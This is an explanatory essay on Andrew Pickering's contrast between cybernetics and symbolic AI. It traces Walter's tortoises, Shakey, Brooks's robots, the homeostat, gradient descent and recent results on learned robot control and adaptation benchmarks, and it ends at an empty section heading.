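# Andrew Pickering on cybernetics, symbolic AI and machine intelligence today

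## What is Pickering's contrast between cybernetics and symbolic AI?

Andrew Pickering, a British historian and philosopher of science, argues that people who wanted to build intelligent machines after the Second World War started from two different ideas of what a brain is for. Researchers in symbolic AI saw the brain as something that stores knowledge and reasons from it. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of feedback and adaptation in animals and machines, saw it as something that acts and adjusts to the results.

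Pickering trained as a theoretical particle physicist, left physics in the mid-1970s and wrote a sociological history of it, *Constructing Quarks* (1984). In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), he described laboratory science as a long negotiation between scientists and materials that resist them. He then turned to cybernetics in *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), which follows a small group who worked in Britain: Grey Walter, a brain researcher; Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist; Stafford Beer, a management consultant; Gordon Pask, who built machines for art and teaching; and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, whom he pairs with the psychiatrist R. D. Laing. Pickering usually calls their work "cybernetics" rather than "British cybernetics". Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose 1948 book popularized the word, used it much more broadly.

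### What a symbolic program does

Symbolic AI is also called GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". A symbolic AI program stores explicit symbols that stand for things in the world and uses rules to derive actions from them. An internal state that stands for something outside the machine is called a representation.

Suppose three blocks sit on a table, with C on top of A and B by itself, and someone wants a tower with A on B and B on C. The program stores the scene as a list of statements: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, nothing is on B, nothing is on C. It also has a rule that a block may move if nothing is on top of it and its destination is free. The rule permits three moves from the opening position. For each one, the program works out the list of statements that would result, and it continues from there until it reaches a list that describes the whole tower. Putting B on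 C first would achieve half the goal but leave A at the bottom of the pile. The plan that works begins by moving C to the table, which achieves neither half of the goal. A robot arm doesn't need to move until the program has found this plan.

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in nearly 59 million, so a program cannot try everything. In Yuk Hui's collection *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (2024), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon dealt with this in the 1950s and 1960s. They treated every problem as a search for a path through a branching maze of possible states, and they gave the program heuristics, or rules of thumb, for choosing a branch. They considered their General Problem Solver a theory of human problem-solving in general. Gerovitch notes that they tended to pick problems with complete and unambiguous descriptions, such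 as chess. The blocks example is similarly convenient because it assumes that nothing disturbs the blocks while the program is planning.

### Two ideas of the brain

Pickering's first chapter draws the contrast, by his own account, very crudely. One side of it treats the brain as an organ of knowledge, full of memories and pictures of the world. He says that this idea comes naturally to him and that it suits academics, who are professional knowers. On his account, GOFAI is the same idea, with traditional philosophy of science turned into algorithms. Philosophers in that tradition examined bodies of statements to see which followed from which. The blocks program does this on a small scale. It applies a rule of inference to its premises (the list) and reaches a conclusion before anything in the room has changed.

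Symbolic AI's resemblance to the philosophers' picture of the mind as a store of statements is hard to deny, and it may have taken that picture from them. But its idea of a search through a maze of choices had other sources. According to Gerovitch, Simon took much of his thinking from econometrics, game theory and the study of how organisations limit the choices of the people in them.

Ashby, by contrast, wrote in 1948 that a biologist sees the brain as "an acting machine" and not a thinking one, because it takes in information in order to do something with it. Pickering calls such a brain performative, meaning that it works by acting and responding rather than by knowing or describing. Its special task, he says, is adaptation, which means coping with situations the animal has never met before. Engineers normally design things to stay the same when their surroundings change, as a good bridge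 does in any weather. The cyberneticians wanted devices that changed with their surroundings. They built such devices as working models of the brain, while AI researchers wrote programs. The best known were Walter's light-seeking robot "tortoises", forerunners of Rodney Brooks's robots, and Ashby's homeostat, which altered its own circuits until it settled into balance with whatever its builder had connected to it.

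*The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering, 2006) retells Beer's report that he had trained young children to solve simultaneous equations using only positive and negative feedback, without teaching them the relevant mathematics. The children got answers by responding to correction, whereas a symbolic program would have needed the algebra. Pickering calls the children a performative mathematical machine. The example is less clean than he makes it, because training by feedback does not rule out representation. Children can form rules that nobody taught them, and correct answers do not show whether these children did.

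Pickering (2008) writes in *Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics* that the cyberneticians wanted to put cognition "in its place", not to deny it. In his account, they saw knowledge as one part of getting along in the world. People revise it as they go, and its value lies in helping them get along better. He takes the same view of science, and told an interviewer in 2003 that he had never argued for doing away with representation. The disagreement with symbolic AI is therefore about whether description or action comes first, and how much description matters. In the blocks program, action follows from a description, whereas for Ashby and the others action came first and a description was useful, if at all, as part of acting.

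### A world that can always surprise

Pickering finds two ontologies, or views of what the world is like, beneath the two brains, and these matter more to him. He says sciences like physics take the world to be knowable. In their view, it consists of quarks, black holes and DNA helices, and scientists will sooner or later find out how these work. In *Pickering's Cybernetics*, a talk to the Cybernetics Society, Pickering (2025) says the cyberneticians he studies saw the world as a place that "can always surprise us" and that nobody will ever fully master. He calls this the ontology of unknowability.

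The nearest thing to Pickering's contrast in the cyberneticians' own writings is Beer's 1959 definition of cybernetics as the science of "exceedingly complex systems". His examples were the brain, the firm and the economy. In his chapter in Hui's collection, Pickering gives two reasons why a system might be exceedingly complex. It may be so intricate that nobody will ever fully understand it, or it may keep changing, so that nobody can pin it down. More data and faster computers make some headway against intricacy, even if Beer was right that they never overcome it completely. They help much less against change, because data describe what has already happened. Beer complained that most firms were like drivers speeding down the motorway with their eyes on the rear-view mirror.

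Beer's claim was about a class of systems, though, while Pickering's is about the whole world. A symbolic AI researcher could accept everything Beer said about economies and reply that three blocks on a table are not exceedingly complex, so a list of statements is enough to describe them. Pickering's wider thesis rules out this reply, but it is hard to see what observation could count against it, since another surprise may always follow the one scientists have just explained. The thesis works better as advice about how to act when our knowledge might fail than as a discovery about what exists.

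In such a world, people try something, see how the world responds, and respond to that in turn. Pickering calls this back-and-forth a dance of agency, a phrase he coined in *The Mangle of Practice*, before he had written about cybernetics. Pask's Musicolour machine of the early 1950s is a small example. It turned a musician's playing into a light show, but its settings drifted with use, so no performer could work out a fixed link between sound and light. If the musician repeated a phrase too often, the machine stopped responding to it (Pask said that it got bored). The musician then had to find something new to play, which altered the machine again, so neither the musician nor the machine controlled the performance.

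### Keeping Wiener at a distance

Wiener complicates this picture because he is the best-known founder and his cybernetics began with weapons work. During the war, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to extrapolate where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it left Wiener with an interest in negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one, as a household thermostat does with temperature.

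Critics have long attacked cybernetics as a science of control, and Pickering thinks this criticism is fair enough for Wiener's thermostat-like version. In Hui's collection, he argues that this kind of control is impossible with an exceedingly complex system. The British cyberneticians used "control" to mean something closer to what Pask called conversation.

The line is less sharp than this suggests, even in Pickering's own writings. In the 2010 book he presents the thermostat as a member of the simplest class of adaptive device, the starting point for the brain models that followed. Ashby based the homeostat on the way a body keeps its blood temperature constant, and Pickering describes it as "a device for staying the same". The mechanisms do differ, since a thermostat has one fixed response to a cold room, while the homeostat tried one change after another to its own circuits until something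 worked. But both machines kept a quantity within limits that a person had set, whereas in a conversation the limits themselves are normally open to discussion.

### Why cybernetics lost ground

Pickering attributes the decline of cybernetics mostly to a lack of jobs. He calls the British cyberneticians amateurs, meaning that no institution held them to account. Ashby built the homeostat in his spare time, and Beer experimented with a tank of pond life in the middle of the night. This left them free to work in psychiatry, factories and theatre, but it also meant that the second generation found no posts and no obvious source of money, as Pickering told Davenport (2021) in *Discovering the Cybernetic Brain*. The subjects that Wiener had brought together in 1948, including brain science, feedback engineering and digital computing, went back to being separate disciplines. In *Cybernetics in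 Action*, a generally admiring review of Pickering's book, Fazi (2011) contrasts the cyberneticians' poverty with the colossal sums spent on digital computers, and wonders what computers people would use today if Beer's biological computers had received as much.

Pickering has recently put more of the blame on the cyberneticians themselves. In the 2025 talk he told the Cybernetics Society that its members had narrowed the field to management and "second-order" cybernetics, which focuses on conversation and the position of the observer. They had abandoned the robots and artworks, and had ignored likely allies, from sociologists to Buddhists. He still has no answer to what he calls the great unsolved problem of how to give such work a regular social basis, and his own attempt at a continuing programme "fizzled out".

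Lack of money explains why few people built cybernetic machines, but it doesn't show that the machines would have worked. Beer and Pask hoped to put a living system, such as a pond, in charge of a factory. They gave up because they could not get one to respond to the things a factory manager cares about. Pickering says that nothing was wrong in principle and that the difficulty was practical. He may be right, but the same could be said of many failed technologies. Goodwin, in *Is the Network a Brain?*, another review of the book, adds that the British tradition had relatively little influence even within cybernetics. If so, symbolic AI never had a strong rival to displace.

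### How much of the history holds

The strongest evidence against Pickering's account comes from Pickering himself. In 2025 he called his search for the common essence of the cyberneticians' writings a mad project and a mistake, since Ashby, Walter and the others each had their own project. "I made up my own story of what they had in common," he said, and that story covers some of their work but by no means all of it. No cybernetician states it explicitly or even used the word "ontology". This admission is franker than anything in his 2010 book, though he also warned readers there that this was "very much my own history".

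A 2003 interview that accompanies Pickering's paper on Beer suggests that his philosophy came before his history of cybernetics. He had been giving entertaining talks about the cyberneticians without knowing why they interested him, until he saw that the homeostat was a small engineering model of the world as he had described it in *The Mangle of Practice*. "They were me, in a sense," he said. The fit between his philosophy and his history is therefore weak evidence for either. That does not make the history false, and in the same interview he insists that documents ought to change a historian's mind.

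Other objections concern what Pickering left out. The historian of economics Philip Mirowski, whose review Goodwin reports, accused him of ignoring the computer, which Mirowski considers emblematic of the cybernetic worldview. Mirowski also pointed out that the US Office of Naval Research had funded Pask, the supposed outsider, for fifteen years. This conflicts with the picture of a British cybernetics untouched by the military and, at least in Pask's case, with the story of a field without steady funding. Ashby's homeostat had a military connection too, since he built it from four Royal Air Force bomb-control units. Mirowski complained as well that the book omits Friedrich Hayek, the economist of self-organising markets, despite his affinity with Beer, and he called Beer "a slightly wackier Herbert Simon". If there is some truth in that joke, it is awkward for Pickering, because Simon was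 a founder of symbolic AI, to which Beer is supposed to be the alternative.

Pickering portrays the cyberneticians as modest people who get along with a world they cannot master, but the historical ones could be immodest. They built models of single brains and of the whole globe, and although they admitted that the models were crude, they hoped for something like a god's view of the whole. Many contemporaries read the brain models reductively, as a bolder kind of behaviourism that explained what happens inside the skull as circuitry. Pickering prefers a non-reductive reading, and the machines are compatible with both.

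Pickering defends the result by saying that it goes deeper than any of the texts he drew it from, and that it lets people see the scattered projects as one way of working and invent new ones. This is a reasonable defence of a philosophical tool, but it doesn't support the claim that a united school of thought lost out to symbolic AI, and anyone who borrows the contrast should drop that claim. Whatever Ashby or Beer believed, we can still ask of any machine whether it needs a description of its surroundings before it can act, and what happens if those surroundings change while it is acting.

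The answers depend on the wiring or the code, and they may not fall neatly on one side. Fazi doubts that representation and performance can be strictly opposed in computing, where the same structure is both a piece of notation and something that runs. The blocks program supports this view. If someone moves B while the program is planning, it will carry out a plan based on B's old position. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the table again after every move. The repaired program still keeps its list of statements, but it now also depends on what it finds on the table.

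## Can a robot act well without a model of its world?

Grey Walter's tortoises are the simplest test of the performative brain because, unlike even the repaired blocks program, they had no list of statements. Walter built the first two, Elmer and Elsie, at home in Bristol with help from his wife Vivian, and was showing them to the press by December 1949. He knew he could not build a model with as many parts as a brain has cells, so he asked whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of parts than on the connections between them. By his count, even two cells allowed seven patterns of activity, since each might rest, work alone, drive the other or take turns with it.

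### How the tortoise worked

Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, reconstructs the machine from Walter's unpublished notes. It ran on three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel, and another turned its steering column, always in the same direction. A photocell on top of the column always pointed where the wheel was heading, and a hood let in light only from the front. The shell hung on a rubber mount, and a knock or a steep slope pushed it against an electrical contact.

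Two valves (vacuum tubes) between the sensors and the motors amplified the photocell's signal one after the other. Each valve controlled a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the two relays set the speeds of the motors.

| Condition | Drive motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor while the photocell scans the room |
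| Moderate light | Full speed | Off | Runs roughly towards the light |
| Bright light | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away from the light |
| Shell touches something | Changes about once a second | Changes about once a second | Butts, turns and recoils until free |

A moderate light switched only the second valve's relay, because the signal had been amplified twice by then. A bright light also switched the first valve's relay, which started the steering again. When the shell touched something, the contact fed the second valve's output back into the first. This turned the amplifier into an oscillator, much as a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker. An oscillator cannot pass on a signal from a photocell, so the tortoise didn't respond to light until about a second after it got free.

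Suppose the tortoise Elsie starts in the dark with a full battery, some way from a hutch that contains a 20-watt lamp and a charger. It loops across the floor until its photocell sweeps past the lamp. The steering then stops, and the tortoise hurries off in whatever direction the wheel is pointing. That direction is usually slightly wrong, so the tortoise drifts off course until the photocell loses the lamp. The wheel then turns through almost a full circle, and the tortoise sets off again on a better line. Close to the hutch, the lamp is bright enough to turn the tortoise away, and it goes back to wandering.

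As the battery runs down, the valves amplify less. The lamp that used to repel the tortoise now affects it like a moderate light, so the tortoise drives straight into the hutch, where the charger holds it until the battery is full. The circuit contains no gauge of the battery's charge and no record of where the hutch is. Walter supplied the link between light and recharging himself, by putting the lamp next to the charger.

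That was the design, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever succeeded. Walter took long-exposure photographs of tortoises with candles on their backs, and two of these show Elsie finding its way into the hutch. But he admitted that most of his creatures, if left alone, "would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to the replacement.

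The four rules produced behaviour that Walter had not wired in. A tortoise placed midway between two equal lights did not get stuck, because its photocell was bound to detect one first. If lightweight objects stood between it and a lamp, it pushed them aside and sometimes left them neatly against the wall. Walter also suggested that a tortoise "dancing" in front of a mirror showed a form of self-recognition, since its headlamp went out whenever the photocell picked up the reflection. Holland is doubtful about the surviving photograph, because the candle would have outshone the headlamp and the track looks like that of a machine approaching a light and bumping into the glass.

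### Shakey and its map

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Shakey, the best-known symbolic robot, in the late 1960s. It had a camera and moved among large blocks in specially prepared rooms. A computer elsewhere turned the camera's images into a model of the rooms, and a planning program then searched for a series of actions that would achieve the goal in the model, much as the blocks program does with its list. The robot moved only after this search. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls this approach sense-model-plan-act.

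Shakey's designers knew that the world might change without the robot detecting it. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, though usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey did not detect the move when it happened, but might later find the block out of place if its current task involved that block. The Cart, a similar robot at Stanford, failed because shadows shifted with the sun during its long runs and caused errors in its estimate of its own position. According to Brooks, these robots were extremely slow even with the most powerful computers available, and they used most of their computing time for perception and building the model, leaving relatively little for planning and acting.

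Shakey's operators, however, could give it a new goal, such as moving a different block to a different room, without changing its wiring. To give a tortoise such as Elsie a new goal, Walter would have had to move the lamp or rebuild the circuit.

### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist, began with the symbolic approach. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he worked on moving a robot arm without collisions, which required a model of everything around the arm and more and more algebra. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalls deciding that animals couldn't work this way, since an insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons. He worked out an alternative during a month at his in-laws' house in Thailand, where he couldn't follow the conversation and had nothing to do but think. MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019) dates this to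 December 1984. He reasoned that evolution must have started with quick connections from sensing to action and then added more without taking the old ones apart.

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. A robot's control system has layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The builder gets the lowest layer working before adding another. A higher layer can replace some of the signals in the layer below, which otherwise carries on as before. Brooks told Jackson in *Rodney Brooks is trying to build a human* that the bottom layer of his early robots avoided obstacles and the next one headed for a target, but avoidance took priority if something was in the way. Brooks says that on the day his group first switched one on, it steered around people who walked up to it. He says other mobile robots of the time computed for 15 minutes and then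 moved a couple of feet.

Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks built in 1988, could follow a person across a room without storing a map of the room or a description of the person. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the layers of its control system. The lowest layer made it stand up, and the next made it walk without sensing anything. When one leg lifted, a small program swung it forward, and another program moved all the other legs back a little. Because those legs were on the ground, this pushed the body forward, although no part of the system had commanded the body to move. Further layers used force sensors to cope with rough ground and whiskers to lift the feet over obstacles. The last layers used heat sensors, so that Genghis walked only when a person was nearby and changed the swing of its legs on one side to follow them.

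In the same paper, Brooks argues against representation on the grounds that "the world is its own best model". A stored model is out of date as soon as something moves, and it leaves out whatever its builder didn't think of. A robot can avoid both problems, and do without a model, if it senses the right things often enough. This works well for Genghis because everything it responds to is under its feet or in front of its sensors.

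### Inheritance or rediscovery?

In his chapter in Hui's collection, Pickering says that the tortoises inspired situated robotics, in which behaviour comes from continual sensing and reacting. He also says that Brooks "re-invented" situated robotics. These are different claims, but both can be true.

Brooks knew about the tortoises. Jackson reports that Brooks tried to build one at about 14, using metal ice-cream tubs and scavenged components, but never got it to work. The web page *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* adds that he had read Walter's book *The Living Brain*. In 1991 he wrote that Walter's machines ranked with the imaginary vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described three decades after them. *Chronicle of cybernetics pioneers* (Brooks, 2010), his review of Pickering's book for *Nature*, says in its summary that the British group "sowed the seeds of robotics".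 Yet his account of how he arrived at subsumption is about insects, evolution and Thailand, and leaves Walter out.

The feature that the two designs most closely share cannot have passed from Walter to Brooks. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden cites a manuscript from around 1960 in which Walter analysed the tortoise as four reflex patterns, some of which override others. She considers this equivalent to subsumption. But Walter never published the manuscript, and Holland printed a long excerpt only in the 1990s, well after Brooks had built Genghis. There was also no school of tortoise-builders to pass the idea on. Boden says that many scientists dismissed the machines as toys, partly because of newspaper publicity, and that electronics was too primitive to take them further until the late 1980s.

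The equivalence is also looser than Boden suggests. Obstacle avoidance overrode light-seeking in the tortoise because the same two valves did both jobs and could not do them at once. Walter could not have added a fifth pattern without redesigning the circuit, whereas Brooks could add a layer to Genghis without changing the others. Brooks himself identifies two limits on Walter's work, the size of vacuum tubes and the lack of a way in cybernetics to break a machine's overall behaviour down into simpler components. So Brooks took from Walter an example of what a robot could be, and probably some of his enthusiasm, but developed the architecture himself.

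### Things out of reach of the sensors

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh gave the classic reply to Brooks in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). He agreed that a creature with well-tuned senses can do a surprising amount without thought, but argued that some tasks depend on things no sensor can detect at the time. People take precautions against dangers that have not yet appeared, and they predict what someone else is about to do. They follow new recipes, turning words into actions they have never performed, and they work out how to rearrange a refrigerator to fit a pot. The world cannot serve as its own model in these cases, because the relevant situation is absent or does not exist yet. Kirsh also argued that concepts make perception and learning easier, so a creature that has them can do far more.

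Brooks replied that such critics had misread him. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him explaining that he rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit goals, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". One example is Toto, a robot that his student Maja Matarić built around 1990. Toto wandered through offices with sonar and a compass. It assigned a small program to each landmark it came across, such as a wall or a corridor, and linked that program to those of neighbouring landmarks. When someone asked Toto to return to a landmark, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's program and showed the robot which way to go.

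This answers part of the objection by making a concession. Toto had no central map for a planner to consult, but it used internal states to represent places it could not currently sense and to choose a route. How much a robot should represent, and in what form, remained in dispute, and neither Toto nor Genghis provided evidence about recipes.

Household robots later began to use maps too. Brooks co-founded iRobot, and according to *The Pransky interview*, his behaviour-based approach underlies the company's products, including more than 12 million home robots sold by about 2015. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners sold in the millions, although they covered a floor by bouncing around it without a map. In 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build one. The map made cleaning a whole floor more efficient, because a robot that knows where it has already been can clean in straight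 rows and, after recharging, return to the spot where it stopped.

### Learned control

Engineers now train many robot controllers instead of writing them layer by layer. A common type is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The American company Physical Intelligence described one, π0.5, in April 2025. When told to "clean the kitchen", for example, the network first produces a short phrase describing the next step, such as picking up a plate. It then generates about one second of arm and wheel movements and repeats the process with new images.

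The company trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing housework, and on much more material from other robots and the web. It then tested the system in homes outside the training data. The robot put dishes in sinks, made beds and hung up towels, in tasks that could last 10 to 15 minutes. When trained on recordings from about 100 homes, it did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as a version that had trained in that home. It still made mistakes in choosing the next step and in carrying it out. In November 2025 the company reported that a successor, π*0.6, had more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks by learning from its own attempts and from human corrections.

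Some of Brooks's design survives in these systems. They sense again after every short burst of movement and work in ordinary rooms that nobody has prepared for them. π0.5 does not build a floor plan before it acts, although its network may or may not have learned some kind of internal model. The hand-built layers are gone, as is the tiny on-board processor that Brooks was proud of. π0.5 also departs from his ban on explicit goals by writing its next goal in words. In 1991 Brooks dismissed attempts to put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one, saying that they only pushed the limits of reasoning a little further away. A learned version of that arrangement now follows instructions that none of his insect-like robots could have used.

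Kirsh's objection also still applies. The π0.5 paper acknowledges that the system uses a fairly limited record of what it has seen, and that more memory would help it move between rooms or remember where things are kept.

Brooks's claim that AI research needs robots has held up less well. Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that an operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a much cheaper one to experiment in. AI agents that write and run software now work in such environments without bodies.

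Brooks remains sceptical about robots themselves, and in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) he argues that companies such as Tesla and Figure will not teach humanoid robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video records nothing of what they sense. He also warns that a full-sized walking robot is dangerous to stand near, because it needs a lot of energy to stay upright and may fall. He expects that successful "humanoids" will eventually have wheels and specialised grippers. Brooks has a commercial interest in this view, since his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. The work with towels and beds suggests that simple grippers and cameras can manage more housework than his emphasis on touch might imply, but it falls far short of the human dexterity that he says the humanoid companies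 are promising.

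## Do neural networks belong with cybernetics or with symbolic AI?

π0.5's engineers trained a neural network instead of writing rules for how to pick up a plate. In a neural network, many simple units pass signals to one another through connections of adjustable strength, and training sets those strengths, or weights. Ashby's homeostat also ended up with settings that its builder had not chosen. If that makes a machine cybernetic, today's neural networks are cybernetic machines, though Pickering groups them with symbolic AI.

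### How the homeostat found its settings

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. When a magnet swung away from its central position, its unit sent the other three a current proportional to the swing, and their currents acted on its magnet in turn. With some settings the magnets came to rest at the centre and returned there after a nudge, but with others each swing caused a larger one.

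When a magnet passed a limit that Ashby set at about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a rotary switch stepped to its next position, which changed the strength or direction of the incoming current. The values on the switch came from a table of random numbers, so each new value was no more likely to work than the last. If the magnet was still past the limit two or three seconds later, the switch moved again. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations, and the switching stopped at the first one that kept the magnets within their limits. Ashby used the term "ultrastability" for this capacity to reconfigure until stable.

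A case with two units is small enough to work out on paper. Let x1 and x2 be the distances of the two magnets from the centre, and x1′ and x2′ the rates at which those distances change:

x1′ = −x1 + a·x2

x2′ = b·x1 − x2

The terms −x1 and −x2 represent the pull on each magnet back towards the centre. The strength of the second magnet's push on the first is a, and the strength of the first's push on the second is b. Suppose a and b can each only be 2 or −2. If a and b are both 2 and both magnets are slightly to the right, the outward push on each is twice as strong as the inward pull, so they both move further from the centre. If a and b are both −2, the magnets move away from the centre in opposite directions. But if a is 2 and b is −2, a swing of the first magnet to the right pushes the second to the left, and the second then pushes the first back towards the centre.

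A disturbance grows or shrinks as e^(λt), where λ = −1 ± √(ab), so it dies away when ab is less than 1. If ab is negative, the magnets swing as they settle. The four possible settings give products of 4, 4, −4 and −4, so half of them are stable. If the machine draws a setting at random each time, it tries two on average.

Ashby tested the real machine by reversing a connection by hand. In one run, the first new setting the machine tried restored stability. After a second reversal, the fourth did. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not planned for when he built the machine. The machine became unstable and then found settings that worked. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

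He compared this with an aircraft's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary one to the wing flaps backwards, it will make a small roll larger and never correct the error. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll larger at first, but would change its own connections once the roll passed the limit.

### A thousand parts

Ashby knew that this method would not scale up to a brain. In his example, a random setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any one environment, and a machine takes one second on average to find a setting that does. Finding a setting that suits three environments takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

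The same thing happens when the number of parts grows. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, a random change gives each an even chance of being right, and all of them must be right together. The machine would need about 2^1000 trials, a number with 302 digits. If it could test each part separately and keep the ones that worked, it would need about 2,000. The homeostat could not keep partial successes in this way. Ashby admitted that it showed "no gradation in success", whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day.

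His remedy was to make the parts partly independent, so that a machine could adapt in one respect without upsetting the others. A learner driver, for example, swerves when changing gear until practice separates the two actions. He tried to build a larger machine on this principle in the 1950s, but the project "foundered in interesting ways", according to Pickering's *Sketches of Another Future* (2010). Pickering takes the scaling problem seriously, but mostly in politics. In his chapter in Hui's collection, he uses it to explain why assemblies in which everyone argues with everyone else tend to exhaust their members before reaching a decision.

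Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes use of partial success. They measure how wrong the network's output is with a single number, the error. A computer then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

Suppose that 1,000 weights all start at 0, that the best value for each is 3, and that the error is the sum of the squared distances from 3. The slope of the error for each weight starts at −6, so the weight should go up. If every step changes each weight by a tenth of its slope, the distance to 3 shrinks by a fifth each time. After 50 steps, all 1,000 weights are within 0.0001 of their best values. Real networks are harder to train, because the weights interact and nobody knows the best values in advance. But calculating all the slopes takes only about as much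 computation as running the network a few times, even with billions of weights.

Gradient descent and Ashby's homeostat both produce settings that nobody chose. Gradient descent uses the error to determine which way to change the weights, so the error has to change smoothly as the weights change. The homeostat had no information about which way to change its settings, but it needed only a limit and a switch, and it could work with whatever Ashby connected to it.

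### What Pickering says

In a single clause of his chapter in Hui's collection, Pickering groups neural networks with symbolic AI. He writes that the idea of the brain as an organ of knowing has dominated mainstream AI from the programs of the mid-1950s to "the neural nets of today". On this view, neural networks changed how AI is engineered but not its picture of the brain.

He said a little more in 2021, when Davenport asked him about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She called it a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs. She said it had learned by trial and error, and nobody could extract a real representation from it. Pickering replied that all knowledge develops in a "black box way", since people cannot know what will work until they have tried it. But he thought neural nets basically did pattern recognition, which he considered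 a poor model of human knowledge because people do not walk around pointing at things and saying "cat" or "dog".

So he accepts that neural networks learn in a cybernetic way, but objects to what they learn to do. The objection fits the image classifiers that made neural networks famous in the 2010s, which only labelled photographs. It fits AlphaGo less well, because a move in Go is an action and the opponent responds to it. Davenport's description doesn't quite fit AlphaGo either. The program kept an exact record of the board and searched ahead through possible moves, much as Newell and Simon's programs did, while its neural networks identified promising moves and evaluated the resulting positions.

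Pattern recognition is also a strange reason to exclude a machine from cybernetics, because one of Pickering's favourite cybernetic devices recognised patterns. In The Santiago Boys' 2022 interview *Andy Pickering*, he describes how Beer and Pask grew metal threads in an electrochemical cell and connected it to a microphone. They trained the cell to respond to different frequencies of sound by rewarding it for useful responses. Pickering stresses that nobody had programmed or built this sense into the cell. He says much the same about the homeostat, which found its own configuration. Both descriptions fit a neural network that has learned to recognise speech.

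The early history is also evidence against his view. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, designed the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks. Rosenblatt (1958) complained that most brain models of the time were "logical contrivances" for performing particular algorithms. He named Ashby as one of the few theorists who had asked how an imperfect network with many random connections could work reliably. Seymour Papert, whose critical 1969 book with Marvin Minsky helped turn researchers away from perceptrons, later retold the story as a fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, neural networks and programmed AI are two daughters of cybernetics, and the programmed sister tries to have the other killed by huntsmen, who represent Papert and Minsky, so that she can keep the Defense Department's money for herself.

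A family tree cannot show how the descendants work, though, and Pickering could reply that neural networks left home long ago.

### Learning and running

A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is usually trained in two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word of stored text. Nothing the network does can change the text, so there is no dance of agency in this stage. In the second, the network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. This is much closer to how Beer and Pask rewarded their cell. When developers then use the network as an agent, it runs a command and uses the result to choose the next one.

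Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, which looks like a clear departure from the homeostat. Pickering points out, though, that the homeostat itself had two modes, one in which it was free to adapt and one in which its inner circuits stayed fixed. Pickering (2023) later ranks machines by what they can do. A thermostat has a goal, but the homeostat ranks higher because it actively searches for a way to reach its goal. On this ranking, a network with fixed weights seems to rank with the thermostat.

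But a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. A language model's next step depends on its context, which is all the text in the current session, including, for example, a command that failed ten minutes ago. Ashby observed that his homeostat follows one fixed set of rules if we count the positions of its switches as part of its state. It appears to rewire itself only when we look at the magnets alone. In a language model, the weights correspond to those fixed rules and the context to the positions of the switches.

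The context is normally lost when a session ends unless someone saves it. The homeostat also usually lost its adaptation to one environment when it adapted to a second. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who does not forget two times two after learning two times three. Neural networks have a similar weakness during training, called catastrophic forgetting, which engineers reduce by mixing old examples in with the new ones.

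### Unfamiliar games

Experiments can test whether a network with fixed weights can adapt to something new. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of reasoning for AI, launched ARC-AGI-3. The test places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to act to find out what its actions do and what its goal is. The Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. These results were good evidence at the time for Pickering's grouping, because the models had a great deal of knowledge but could hardly adapt.

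That evidence is now outdated. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This is performative adaptation in Pickering's sense, because the test scores a system on what it achieves in an unfamiliar environment.

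The difference between the scores, however, shows how much depends on the arrangements people make around a network, just as Elsie's ability to recharge depended on where Walter put the lamp. Developers also trained new models between March and November, so the rise from 1% to 70% did not come from a single system learning by playing, and some of the adapting took place in their laboratories.

### Beyond cats and dogs

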